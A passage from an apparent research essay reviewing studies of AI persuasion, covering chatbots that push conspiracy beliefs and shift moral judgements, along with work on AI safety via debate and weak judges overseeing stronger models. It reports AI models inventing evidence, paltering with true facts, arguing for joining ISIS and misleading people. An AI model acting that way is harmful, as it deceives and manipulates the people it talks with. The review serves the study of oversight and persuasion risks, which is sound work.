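The third experiment tested a simple safeguard. The researchers no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. It became roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but remained about as effective at debunking them. The difference was large, but Costello and colleagues treat the results as exploratory because they did not separately preregister this experiment (file a plan before collecting data).

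It arose in two ways. In about 15 percent of the conversations where the AI was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and belief fell by 14 points. In these conversations, the AI often began by laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In the rest, the AI did argue for the theory but had only 64 percent of the standard model's effect.

An accuracy rule therefore looks attractive for a hearing. It would greatly weaken an advocate who needed to make evidence up, with little effect on one who had good evidence. But some of the benefit came from an advocate changing sides, and when that happens, the value system it was representing has not had its case heard.

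The AI could still mislead people to some extent under this rule. The accurate version raised belief by 4.6 points, and in the first two experiments, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised it by about 11 points. Psychologists use the term "paltering" for using true statements to create a false impression. The AI could stress suspicious facts, leave out the context, or put two true claims side by side so that they seemed connected.

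For instance, an AI advocate for the doctrine of a suffering lower class could truthfully tell the panel that some societies with hereditary rank lasted for many centuries. If it left out the revolts and the punishments for leaving one's rank, the panel might conclude that the people at the bottom had accepted their place. Checking each statement separately would not reveal the omission, and the twelve panel members are unlikely to know the history well enough to notice it.

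A rule about accuracy also covers only some of what the panel has to decide. Software can check whether a society lasted for six hundred years, but it can't check in the same way whether the glory of rulers could ever justify the suffering of those beneath them. An advocate could argue that it does while keeping every factual claim accurate.

### One model that refused

In the last experiment, three of the four models followed their instructions between 88 and 97 percent of the time. The fourth, GPT-5.2, had the same prompt and the same permission to invent evidence, but it argued for the theory in only 21 percent of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5 percent and declined in most of the rest. People assigned to hear the case for their theory believed it 14 points less afterward. Fewer than 4 percent of the claims GPT-5.2 made in these conversations were false.

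All four models ran with their developers' default settings. Developers can evidently build a capable model that is reluctant to promote falsehoods, but the developers of three of these four models either had not tried or had not succeeded. Whether AI persuasion favours the truth therefore depends partly on companies' decisions about each model. GPT-5.2's reluctance is welcome in a chatbot that talks to the public, but it would make the model an unreliable advocate in a hearing, where somebody has to present the case that looks wrong.

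### What people will say in public

The same experiment found a much clearer advantage for the truth in what people were willing to post online. Participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. Among those who heard the case against the theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Among those who heard Claude or Grok argue for it, the share who would post in favour rose by only about 9 points, which was not statistically significant for either model, even though private belief had moved by over 20 points on its own scale.

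Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care in public because spreading false information can damage their reputation. Making adjudicators vote openly and sign their reasons might therefore make them more careful, but concern for their reputation would also discourage them from expressing views that are unpopular and correct. If nearly everyone found a doctrine repugnant, an open vote would push the panel towards excluding it, whether or not exclusion was justified. Open voting would probably reduce false admissions but increase false exclusions.

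### Who is easiest to move

Some people were much easier to persuade than others. Costello and colleagues estimated how much a person's belief in a theory would differ depending on whether they heard the case for it or the case against it. The difference averaged 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most persuadable quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions. Frequent AI users were harder to persuade, and people with more education were slightly harder to persuade. Political views, religion and age made no reliable difference.

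A panel of sceptical, experienced AI users might therefore be harder to mislead, but it would also be harder to correct. It is less clear what these experiments imply for a panel that has already made up its mind. The 2026 experiments excluded anyone whose rating was below 25, so an adjudicator who rated the doctrine's claim at 8 could not have taken part. They show that AI can push undecided people about as far towards a false conclusion as towards a true one, but they did not test whether it can make someone who starts out nearly certain undecided.

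## Can AI conversation change moral judgements?

Facts alone can't settle the moral questions before the panel, whereas they can usually show whether a conspiracy theory is true. AI systems might not be persuasive about such questions, because much of moral judgement is emotional and people tend to resist when they suspect that someone wants to change their principles. But an AI system may seem to have no agenda of its own, and it can patiently apply a principle to one case after another. Two studies from April 2026 tested whether AI systems can change people's moral judgements, and the judgements changed in both.

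### Rules against consequences

For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-4o: a deontological one, which evaluated actions by whether they broke moral rules, and a utilitarian one, which evaluated them by their total effect on wellbeing. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and judged the dilemma again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone once more.

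Every dilemma asked whether some harmful action was appropriate. Counting how often people said yes would not reveal why they said it, because someone who approves of killing one person to save five may care a great deal about the five or very little about killing. The process dissociation method separates these two explanations by using two kinds of dilemma. In ten of them, the harm does more good than bad, so rules and consequences conflict. In the other ten, a similar harm achieves too little to be worth it, so both principles reject it. For example, one dilemma might involve torturing a man to stop a deadly bomb, and its partner torturing him to stop a prank with paint. The method then calculates two scores:

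consequence score = share of not-worthwhile harms rejected − share of worthwhile harms rejected

rule score = share of worthwhile harms rejected ÷ (1 − consequence score)

The consequence score measures how much a person's answers depend on the outcome. The rule score estimates how often they reject harm when the outcome doesn't decide their answer. Suppose an adjudicator rejects nine of the ten harms that aren't worth it and six of the ten that are. Her consequence score is 0.3 and her rule score is about 0.86. If she talks to the utilitarian chatbot and then rejects only three of the harms that are worth it, with her other answers unchanged, her consequence score doubles to 0.6 but her rule score falls only to 0.75. She now cares more about outcomes but keeps most of her objection to harming people.

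The average scores in the table are standardised, so 0 is about average for the experiment and a difference of 1 is roughly the typical spread among participants.

| Chatbot | Score | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Rule | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Consequence | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Rule | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Consequence | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

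Each chatbot raised the score that matched its principles and did not significantly change the other score. Two weeks later, 72 percent of the deontological chatbot's effect and 81 percent of the utilitarian chatbot's effect remained.

The experiment had no group that went without a chatbot, so judging the same dilemmas three times could by itself have changed people's answers. But that couldn't explain why two randomly assigned groups moved in different directions. A more serious problem is that people discussed the same dilemmas that measured their principles, so they may simply have remembered what they had decided about each one. They also had a lot of exposure, at about 49 exchanges each, and 34 of the 160 people recruited did not finish.

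The results can't show whether anyone's moral judgement improved, because the researchers had no correct answers to compare it with. But the direction in which people's views shifted depended on the chatbot they happened to get, and that is a poor reason to hold a moral view.

### From dilemmas to policies

In the second experiment, Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned 274 Americans to judge the dilemmas with one of the chatbots or alone. Each chatbot again raised the matching score compared with the control group, and this time the deontological one also lowered the consequence score. Participants then rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed, including abortion rights, compulsory organ donation and the torture of terrorists.

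Lyu and colleagues estimated the chatbots' indirect effect on policy views by measuring how much each chatbot changed people's scores, and then how closely those scores were associated with support for each policy. By this estimate, the deontological chatbot lowered agreement with torturing terrorists by 0.31 points on a seven-point scale and agreement with abortion rights by 0.52. The utilitarian chatbot had no clear indirect effect on any policy. The second step relies on a correlation. The scores were not randomly assigned, so people with high rule scores may differ from others in ways that also affect their politics. The evidence that the chatbots changed policy views is therefore weaker than the evidence that they changed the scores.

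The deontological chatbot's indirect effect was negative for all 11 policies, even though gun restrictions and the death penalty usually appeal to different people. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who are thinking about moral rules become reluctant to take any active step that might be wrong, and so prefer to leave things as they are. If so, the wording of the question could affect a panel's verdict. Adjudicators might see it as risky to grant the doctrine's adherents one percent, but also see it as risky to take that one percent away if the question were put that way.

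### Five minutes on a minor wrong

The second study from April 2026 used much shorter conversations, and the chatbot hid its purpose. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed 53 people in Hong Kong eight scenarios, such as a manager promoting a poorly performing relative. Participants rated each scenario from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the scenario again. For four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the wrongdoing and tried to change the participant's rating. For the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

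The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the person's first rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and in a random direction if it was exactly 5. Among the 47 people who returned after two weeks, the ratings that the chatbot had tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and were 6.8 at the follow-up. Only 26 of these people had scenarios on which the chatbot argued for strictness, and those ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. On a scale from 0 to 100, the immediate changes were about 6 points towards leniency and 16 towards strictness.

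People's views on how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved changed less, and inconsistently. This is relevant to a hearing because denying a group its share is closer to deciding a punishment than to rating how wrong something is.

Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that people did not notice the attempt to influence them. They may be right, but the test is indirect. Someone could find the neutral chatbot convincing about cats and the persuasive one equally convincing about nepotism, and still suspect that the persuasive one was meant to change her mind.

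### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but they would tend to drift there without it because of regression to the mean. A person who rates a scenario 8 may think it deserves a 7, but have rated it higher because she was in a severe mood or rushing to answer within the 13 seconds allowed. Her next rating will probably be lower even if nobody talks to her.

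The average rating for the neutral conversations hardly changed, but high ratings tend to drift down and low ratings tend to drift up, so the two movements could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues' overall persuasion score has the same problem. It counted any movement towards the middle as a success for the persuasive chatbot, but upward and downward movements could offset each other for the neutral one.

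Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by separating the neutral scenarios that people had first rated above 5 from those rated below 5. Neither group's ratings changed significantly right after the conversation, but the ratings the chatbot had targeted did. The immediate effect therefore seems real.

The effect at two weeks is more doubtful. By then, people had significantly lowered their ratings of the neutral scenarios that they had first rated above 5, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but it also means the gap between the persuaded ratings and comparable unpersuaded ones had narrowed. They do not report the best test, which would compare the total change from the first rating to the follow-up in scenarios that started equally high. They also say the effect grew stronger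 over the two weeks, but the ratings at the follow-up did not differ significantly from those right after the conversation.

Lyu and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random, regardless of people's first answers, so their experiment avoids this weakness and is the better evidence that moral persuasion by AI can last two weeks. Neither study followed people longer than that, and most of AI's effect on British policy opinions had disappeared by ten months.

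### Verdicts, reasons and neutral assistants

If people were responding to the chatbots' arguments, a bare verdict should have less influence than a verdict with reasons. The evidence for this is mixed. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia a set of dilemmas about sacrificing some lives to save others. Some heard recorded answers that they believed came from an AI system. When the recording included a sentence or two of moral reasoning, people went along with it about as often as with a unanimous group of six other people, and more often than with a recording that gave only a verdict. But the article is inconsistent about which way the supposed AI leaned, so the result is hard to interpret. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), which also concerns sacrificing one life to save five, found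 that the advice influenced people's judgements even without reasons.

In the Russian experiment, 56 percent of the answers people gave aloud under human pressure differed from the ones they wrote down privately. With the reasoning AI, under 3 percent did. People seem to have agreed sincerely with the AI but only pretended to agree with the humans.

Knowing that an argument comes from an AI system may make people more resistant to it on moral questions. *A moral Turing test* reports that people agreed less with moral judgements they believed were AI-generated, whether or not they were right about the source. Tomaino's experiments on everyday questions, such as when to exercise, had the opposite result, so the effect of an AI label on a panel is hard to predict.

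Even an AI system that isn't arguing for a side can briefly affect people's values. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to give advice on other people's real dilemmas. Some could first discuss the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything. Compared with people who read a fixed AI-written text, this group then gave more weight to personal interests, especially personal advancement, relative to social concerns. The difference had almost vanished by the next dilemma, which participants handled without AI. The change that Lyu and colleagues found lasted much longer. Their chatbots argued for a principle, and for longer, but their participants also returned to dilemmas they had already discussed, while Rahman and colleagues used a new one each time.

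### How firmly people hold moral views

People can lose track of their own moral opinions even when nobody argues with them. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park in Sweden to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Participants were then asked to turn back to the first page, read some of their answers aloud and explain them. By then a hidden slip of paper had come off that page, which reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to agree that it should be permitted.

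Participants corrected slightly under half of the reversals, and 69 percent of participants missed at least one. Three raters who did not know participants' original views judged that 53 percent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants with stronger opinions on a statement were more likely to notice a reversal, but even when they had chosen 1 or 9, they missed 31 percent of the reversals. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general did no better than anyone else.

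Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that researchers have found this effect, known as choice blindness, in various domains. The effect is easy to overinterpret, because a person who sees her own mark beside a statement has good reason to think she agreed with it, and Hall and colleagues did not test whether the reversed opinions lasted. Still, their results suggest that asking potential adjudicators how firm their convictions are would be a poor way to choose a panel. They also suggest that an adjudicator could defend her verdict fluently without having reached it for the reasons she gives.

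The statements concerned disputed questions, such as prostitution and sheltering illegal immigrants, on which most people can see merit in both sides. People would presumably have noticed if the slip had reversed their answers on a more settled question, such as slavery.

### Views that people find repugnant

There appears to be no published experiment in which an AI system tried to persuade people to accept a moral view they found repugnant. Searches of preprints found none, though one may exist elsewhere.

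Researchers have tended to choose subjects on which people change their minds easily. Teng and colleagues picked scenarios that people in a pilot study had rated near the midpoint, so that opinion could shift either way. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because it is not a prominent issue, which they expected to make persuasion easier. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes nine experiments with 10,101 people, but they covered public policy, finance and health. Lyu and colleagues did ask about torture, but neither of their chatbots argued for it.

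Trying to talk people into supporting atrocities also raises ethical objections. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, avoided these by having AI systems play the listeners. The simulated listeners started with a belief in the statement of between 0 and 20 out of 100, a range that includes the adjudicator who starts at 8. Leading models of the time were often willing to argue for terrible things. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, argued for joining the terrorist group ISIS by suggesting that peaceful methods might be too weak to overcome injustice. But the study counted attempts to persuade, not successes, and a model playing a horrified person may not react as a real one would.

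The closest precedent with human participants used written arguments and no AI. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, gave people a story about incest between consenting adult siblings and an argument that it was morally acceptable. A strong argument was more persuasive than a weak one, but only when people had extra time to reflect. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two attempts to replicate this result with Czech students. Among 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor two minutes of reflection made a detectable difference. Among 717, the stronger argument was slightly more persuasive, whether or not students had time to reflect.

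These experiments compared better arguments with worse ones, so they don't show how much a long conversation could change someone's moral judgement. They suggest that improving an argument may do little to overcome a strong moral aversion. Someone arguing for tolerating the siblings could also point out that both had consented, an advantage that an advocate for the suffering lower class would lack.

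## Do human judges decide well when equally capable AIs argue both sides?

Nearly all the AI persuaders discussed so far argued unopposed. An adjudicator at a hearing would also hear a second AI system, about as capable as the first, whose job is to expose the first one's errors. Economists and AI researchers have both given reasons to expect this to help her reach the right verdict. Experiments with human judges suggest that it usually does, but the improvement ranges from modest to large, and many judges still choose the wrong answer.

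### Why competition might bring out the facts

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) models a decision-maker who gets her information from people with a stake in her decision. They can withhold facts but can't lie. A shrewd decision-maker may need to hear from only one of them. If a man selling a car says nothing about its brakes, she can assume they are bad. He knows she will assume this, so he will mention the brakes whenever they are good. This works only if she knows what he wants and what he is in a position to know.

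Someone less shrewd can rely on competition between the parties instead. If she is about to choose differently than she would if she knew everything, and at least one party prefers the fully informed choice, that party has a reason to tell her what she is missing. She then only has to respond correctly to the facts, without understanding anyone's motives.

A hearing fits part of this model well. The two advocates want opposite verdicts, so one of them wants the verdict that a fully informed panel would reach, and therefore wants the panel to be fully informed. Suppose the panel is about to admit the doctrine of the suffering lower class because it doesn't know that the rulers punish people who try to leave. The advocate for exclusion will tell the panel about the punishment.

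The model's other assumptions are harder to meet. The advocate who would benefit from a fact has to know it, which is more likely if both advocates are highly capable. The model also assumes that neither advocate can get away with lying, but real AI systems invent evidence when their instructions permit it, and listeners hardly notice. Finally, the panel must reach the right verdict once it has all the facts. That may be a reasonable assumption when the question is whether people can leave, but when the question is whether the glory of rulers could justify anyone's suffering, much of the difficulty is in judging the facts correctly.

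In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked who would bother to look for the facts. In their model, searching for evidence takes effort that nobody else can observe, so an investigator's pay can depend only on the final decision. Suppose a single investigator is rewarded whenever his findings change the status quo. Once he has found evidence for one side, finding evidence for the other can only hurt him, because the two would cancel out and leave the status quo in place. Rewarding him for keeping the status quo is no better, since he could earn that reward without searching.

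For example, suppose that each search takes the investigator 1 unit of effort and has a 40 percent chance of finding something. If he searches on one side only, he brings about a change 40 percent of the time. If he searches on both sides, he brings about a change only when he finds evidence for exactly one of them, which happens 48 percent of the time. The second search improves his chances by only 8 percentage points, so he needs a reward of at least 12.5 units to justify it. If an advocate earns a reward only when her own side wins, and her opponent is also searching, her search raises her chance of winning from 0 to 24 percent, so a reward of just over 4 units is enough. The average total reward would be 2 units for the two advocates, compared with 6 for the neutral investigator. If each search had a 50 percent chance of success or better, no reward of this type would make the investigator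 search both sides.

This argument applies less clearly to AI systems, which don't need wages. The organisers of a hearing could instruct one system to research both sides thoroughly. But developers train AI systems with rewards, and a system that had learned to produce decisive findings might also stop searching too early. A stronger reason for having two AI advocates is probably that the panel couldn't easily tell if a single neutral system was mistaken or biased.

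### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having them compete on questions that are too hard for people to check. Two systems each give an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a human picks as the winner the one that said the most true and useful things. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, each system does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can.

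One of their examples shows how a judge could settle a question far beyond her own abilities. Suppose Alice, an AI system, says how many prime numbers there are below a billion. No person could count them, but Bob, the opposing system, thinks Alice's figure is wrong. Alice has to say how many primes are in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these figures must be wrong too, because they have to add up to the total. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice has to split that range in the same way. After about thirty splits, they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

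Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, to describe which problems a judge could settle with help from AI systems. A judge who can do only a manageable amount of calculation can settle problems whose solutions are easy to check once found, if she hears from one AI system. If she watches two systems debate perfectly, she can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a manageable amount of memory, even if the computer would need an astronomically long time. Irving and colleagues offered this result as an analogy for debates in ordinary language. They also tested the idea on an AI judge that had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The judge was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 percent when two opposing debaters chose them.

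The original theory required the honest debater to do an impractical amount of computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions of debate in which the honest side can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest side that does far more. This is encouraging for debates in which the two advocates are not quite equal.

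But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that formal analyses of debate treat the human's judgements as defining what is correct. This is harmless when the last step is to check whether a number is prime, but it is a problem for moral questions. In the hearing, the last step might be to decide whether it is ever acceptable to make people suffer for the glory of others. If the panel's answer is correct by definition, the panel can't make a false exclusion by getting this question wrong. The hearing exists partly because people worry that a majority's moral reactions could be mistaken, and the formal analyses can't address that worry.

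Irving and colleagues had doubts about using debate for moral questions. They thought someone could easily believe that debate would work for telling cats from dogs in photographs yet doubt that it would work for complex moral questions, because people may not let go of mistaken moral sentiments. They also worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the other may be unable to change the judge's mind.

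The original proposal also differs from a hearing in that debaters choose which answer to defend. Both may choose the same one, so nobody has to argue for something false. A hearing assigns one advocate to each verdict, so if one verdict is wrong, somebody has to defend it. The main experiments with human judges also assign sides, which makes them closer to a hearing than to the original proposal.

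### Debaters who can quote their sources

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports that in previous experiments, debates of one or two turns on questions about long texts did not significantly improve judges' accuracy.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got much better results with a similar task in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read a science-fiction story and argued for opposite answers to a question about it. The judge never saw the story. Each debater had three turns of up to 150 words and could quote from the text. Software marked every quotation as genuine or unverified, and judges were told to trust only the genuine ones.

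Human judges picked the right answer 60 percent of the time without help, 78 percent with consultancy, and 88 percent with debate. In consultancy, they heard from a single AI system, which argued for the wrong answer in half of the cases. The debate result is close to the 89 percent that Khan and colleagues give as the minimum to expect from people who can read the story. Judges also had a good sense of when they were right. In one version of the debates, they were at least 75 percent confident on about two-thirds of the questions, and they answered 94 percent of those correctly.

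Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people, gave them weeks of practice, and kept the 21 who did best on measures such as the quality of their explanations, so the judges were not typical members of the public. This isn't necessarily a flaw, since an adjudicator could have similar training. More surprisingly, judges who could question the debaters did no better than judges who only read the transcript, so the panel's right to question the advocates may be less useful than it seems.

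Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of making the AI systems more persuasive. In one method, a debater wrote up to sixteen versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges were right more often when both debaters were more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones, but less often when a lone consultant was more persuasive. If this held generally, superhuman persuasive skill would be dangerous in a single adviser but useful in two equally skilled AIs arguing opposite sides.

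The judges in that part of the study were AI systems, but there is some indirect evidence that the same would be true of people. When human judges got a debate wrong, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations. A better advocate might have won those debates. But this doesn't show that human judges would keep improving as both advocates became far more capable than they are.

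The quotations were probably essential. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right, and a judge who hadn't read the real story could not tell. Some disputes at a hearing would be similar. For example, if the doctrine has a written law about leaving the lower class, each advocate can quote it and software can check the quotation.

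### What happens without a hidden text

The debaters' advantage was artificial because it came only from knowing a story hidden from the judge, who could otherwise follow their reasoning. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions. Some had a hidden text, and others covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, where the debaters' only advantage was greater capability. All the judges were AI systems, mostly weaker than the debaters.

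Debate again beat consultancy throughout, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Having the judge answer alone is a more demanding baseline. Debate beat it when there was a text hidden from the judge, except with the weakest judge. When there was no hidden text, debate made little or no difference for judges moderately weaker than the debaters, and the weakest judge did worse with debate than alone. Where there was a hidden text, judges did best when they could read it themselves.

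Kenton and colleagues also let the AI system choose which answer to defend. A judge who heard only that system was about equally likely to believe it whether its answer was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made the judge much more likely to notice when the system was wrong, but somewhat less likely to agree when it was right. This suggests that a second advocate in a hearing would mainly protect the judge from being misled when the first is wrong.

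More persuasive debaters improved accuracy here too, but by less than Khan and colleagues had found. Other evidence suggests that the gap between debaters and judges matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes work by Engels and colleagues, who studied weaker overseers and stronger AI systems in four games. For a given difference in skill, debate gave the overseer the best chance of success, but under every method that chance fell as the stronger system became more capable. The two findings come from different tasks, so they don't directly conflict, but they make it risky to assume that the trend in Khan and colleagues' experiment would continue up to superhuman advocates.

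### A test with hundreds of human judges

AI judges are an uncertain guide to human ones. For the most informative recent experiment with people, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) analysed decisions by 507 judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as nuclear fusion and the 3D printing of human organs. One pair was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research that came to nothing. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements over three rounds of up to 100 words each. The debaters had no hidden text and no tool for verifying quotations.

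Each judge first gave her view on the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. She then chose between the two specific statements, read the debate, and chose again. The researchers could compare her two choices to see how often debate corrected a mistake or caused one.

In the main result, the share of 92 judges with the right answer rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent afterwards, a statistically significant increase. Another 80 judges questioned a single AI consultant, and their accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3 percent to 48.8 percent.

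Debate clearly did more than make the judges guess again, even though only 57.6 percent of them were right afterwards. There were two answers to choose from, and people flipping coins would do at least this well about 9 percent of the time. But of the 54 judges (out of 92) who started out wrong, 19 (35 percent) switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who started out right (11 percent) switched to the wrong one. With a single consultant, the equivalent figures were 41 percent and 44 percent, so consultants changed more minds but without any tendency towards the truth.

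Judges' confidence rose from 58 to 68 on a 100-point scale after a debate, and from 57 to 73 after a consultancy, even though the consultancy taught them nothing on average. A panel's greater confidence after a hearing is therefore not good evidence that it has learned something. Confidence still helped somewhat in telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Among people who had read a debate and were at least 75 percent confident, 74 percent were right, compared with 61 percent of everyone in the same analysis. This is much lower than the 94 percent that Khan and colleagues found at the same level of confidence, when judges were better trained and had verified quotations.

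Accuracy depended heavily on people's beliefs about the general topic. Among those who were right about it, accuracy rose from 62 to 70 percent. It rose more among those who were wrong, from 20 to 44 percent, but most of them still chose the false statement after hearing an equally capable AI system argue against it. The same might be true of people who come to a hearing with a mistaken picture of a doctrine.

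Another 89 judges read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same general topic. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, almost the same as judges whose second question matched the debate. But this was not significantly better than chance, so it is only weak evidence that what they learned carried over.

### Groups of judges and AI judges

Carro and colleagues also looked at whether groups decide better than individuals. They put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the fact and worked out how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent afterwards. When they gave more confident people's votes more weight, accuracy was 45.8 percent before the debate and 65.3 percent afterwards, the best result for human judges in the study.

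The members of each group never met, so they could not have reached better answers through discussion. Voting helps mainly because two people who are right can outvote one who is wrong. Across the experiments from which the groups were drawn, individuals were right about 59 percent of the time after reading a debate. If three such people make their mistakes independently, their majority has a 63 percent chance of being right, which is about what Carro and colleagues found. The benefit would be smaller if the members had all grown up with the same moral views, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

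Discussion did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. In one version of the experiment, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small online groups for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it. In another version, 105 people each talked with two AI systems instructed to defend opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, which could easily be chance. A real panel would have much more than ten minutes, so this is weak evidence against letting judges deliberate. But it does suggest that discussion does not reliably correct mistakes that remain after the debate.

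Carro and colleagues tested AI judges in place of humans, collecting over 75,000 decisions, and found that debate gave no consistent benefit. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, which may have been due to chance, and that of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The larger models had probably seen many of the facts in training, so they had less to gain. When the researchers instructed AI judges to hold a general belief, true for half of the judges and false for the rest, debate significantly helped some models but not others.

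In groups of AI judges made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who disagreed with the majority often gave in. Judges abandoned right answers under this pressure somewhat more often than wrong ones. Forcing these groups to agree reduced their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. In groups of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. These judges also had different simulated personalities, so it is hard to say which kind of variety mattered.

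These results are a practical reason to keep human adjudicators in hearings, in addition to the worry about handing over the choice of values. If debate can help people without helping AI judges, the earlier findings of Kenton and colleagues may understate how much it helps people. Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters helped AI judges may also not apply to human judges.

Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them. The questions were also simple enough that a judge could understand both answers without following a long chain of reasoning. A hearing about a whole way of life would be harder to follow.

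### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate about COVID-19, a subject on which people had strong views. They recruited 34 Americans with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of the scientific consensus. The participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. In some sessions they questioned two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides. In others they questioned only one, which was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The AIs could cite scientific sources.

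Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while accuracy with a single AI system went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. After debates, accuracy improved by about 7 points both for participants who already trusted the scientific consensus and for those who did not.

The differences were most striking among people with mainstream views. When they started with the right answer and a lone AI system argued against it, they kept the right answer only 39.5 percent of the time. Their broadly accurate beliefs about the pandemic gave them little protection against a fluent argument for a specific falsehood. Adding a second AI system to argue the other side did protect them. They went from right to wrong in only 8.6 percent of their debates, compared with 22.9 percent of all their sessions with a single system.

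Debate was better at protecting right answers than at correcting confident wrong ones. Among judges at least 70 percent sure of a wrong answer, only a third switched to the right one after a debate, compared with 42 percent after hearing from a single AI system, although the difference could be due to chance. Judges who were wrong but unsure corrected themselves 62 percent of the time after a debate. This is a problem for a hearing about a repugnant doctrine, because nearly everyone on the panel will start out confident that it deserves nothing. If that view is right, an advocate for exclusion should help them keep it, but these figures suggest that most of them would also keep it if it were wrong.

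People can also defer too much to an AI they believe is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The participants could consult GPT-3.5, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them first read an argument by the AI for each of the two possible answers. That half was right 73 percent of the time and the other half 69 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75 percent of the time, so people would have done slightly better by copying its answers.

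Reading both arguments did help on the questions the AI had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but the result fits what Kenton and colleagues found with AI judges. Hearing the other side is most useful when the AI system the judge is inclined to trust is wrong, and less useful or even slightly harmful when that system is right.

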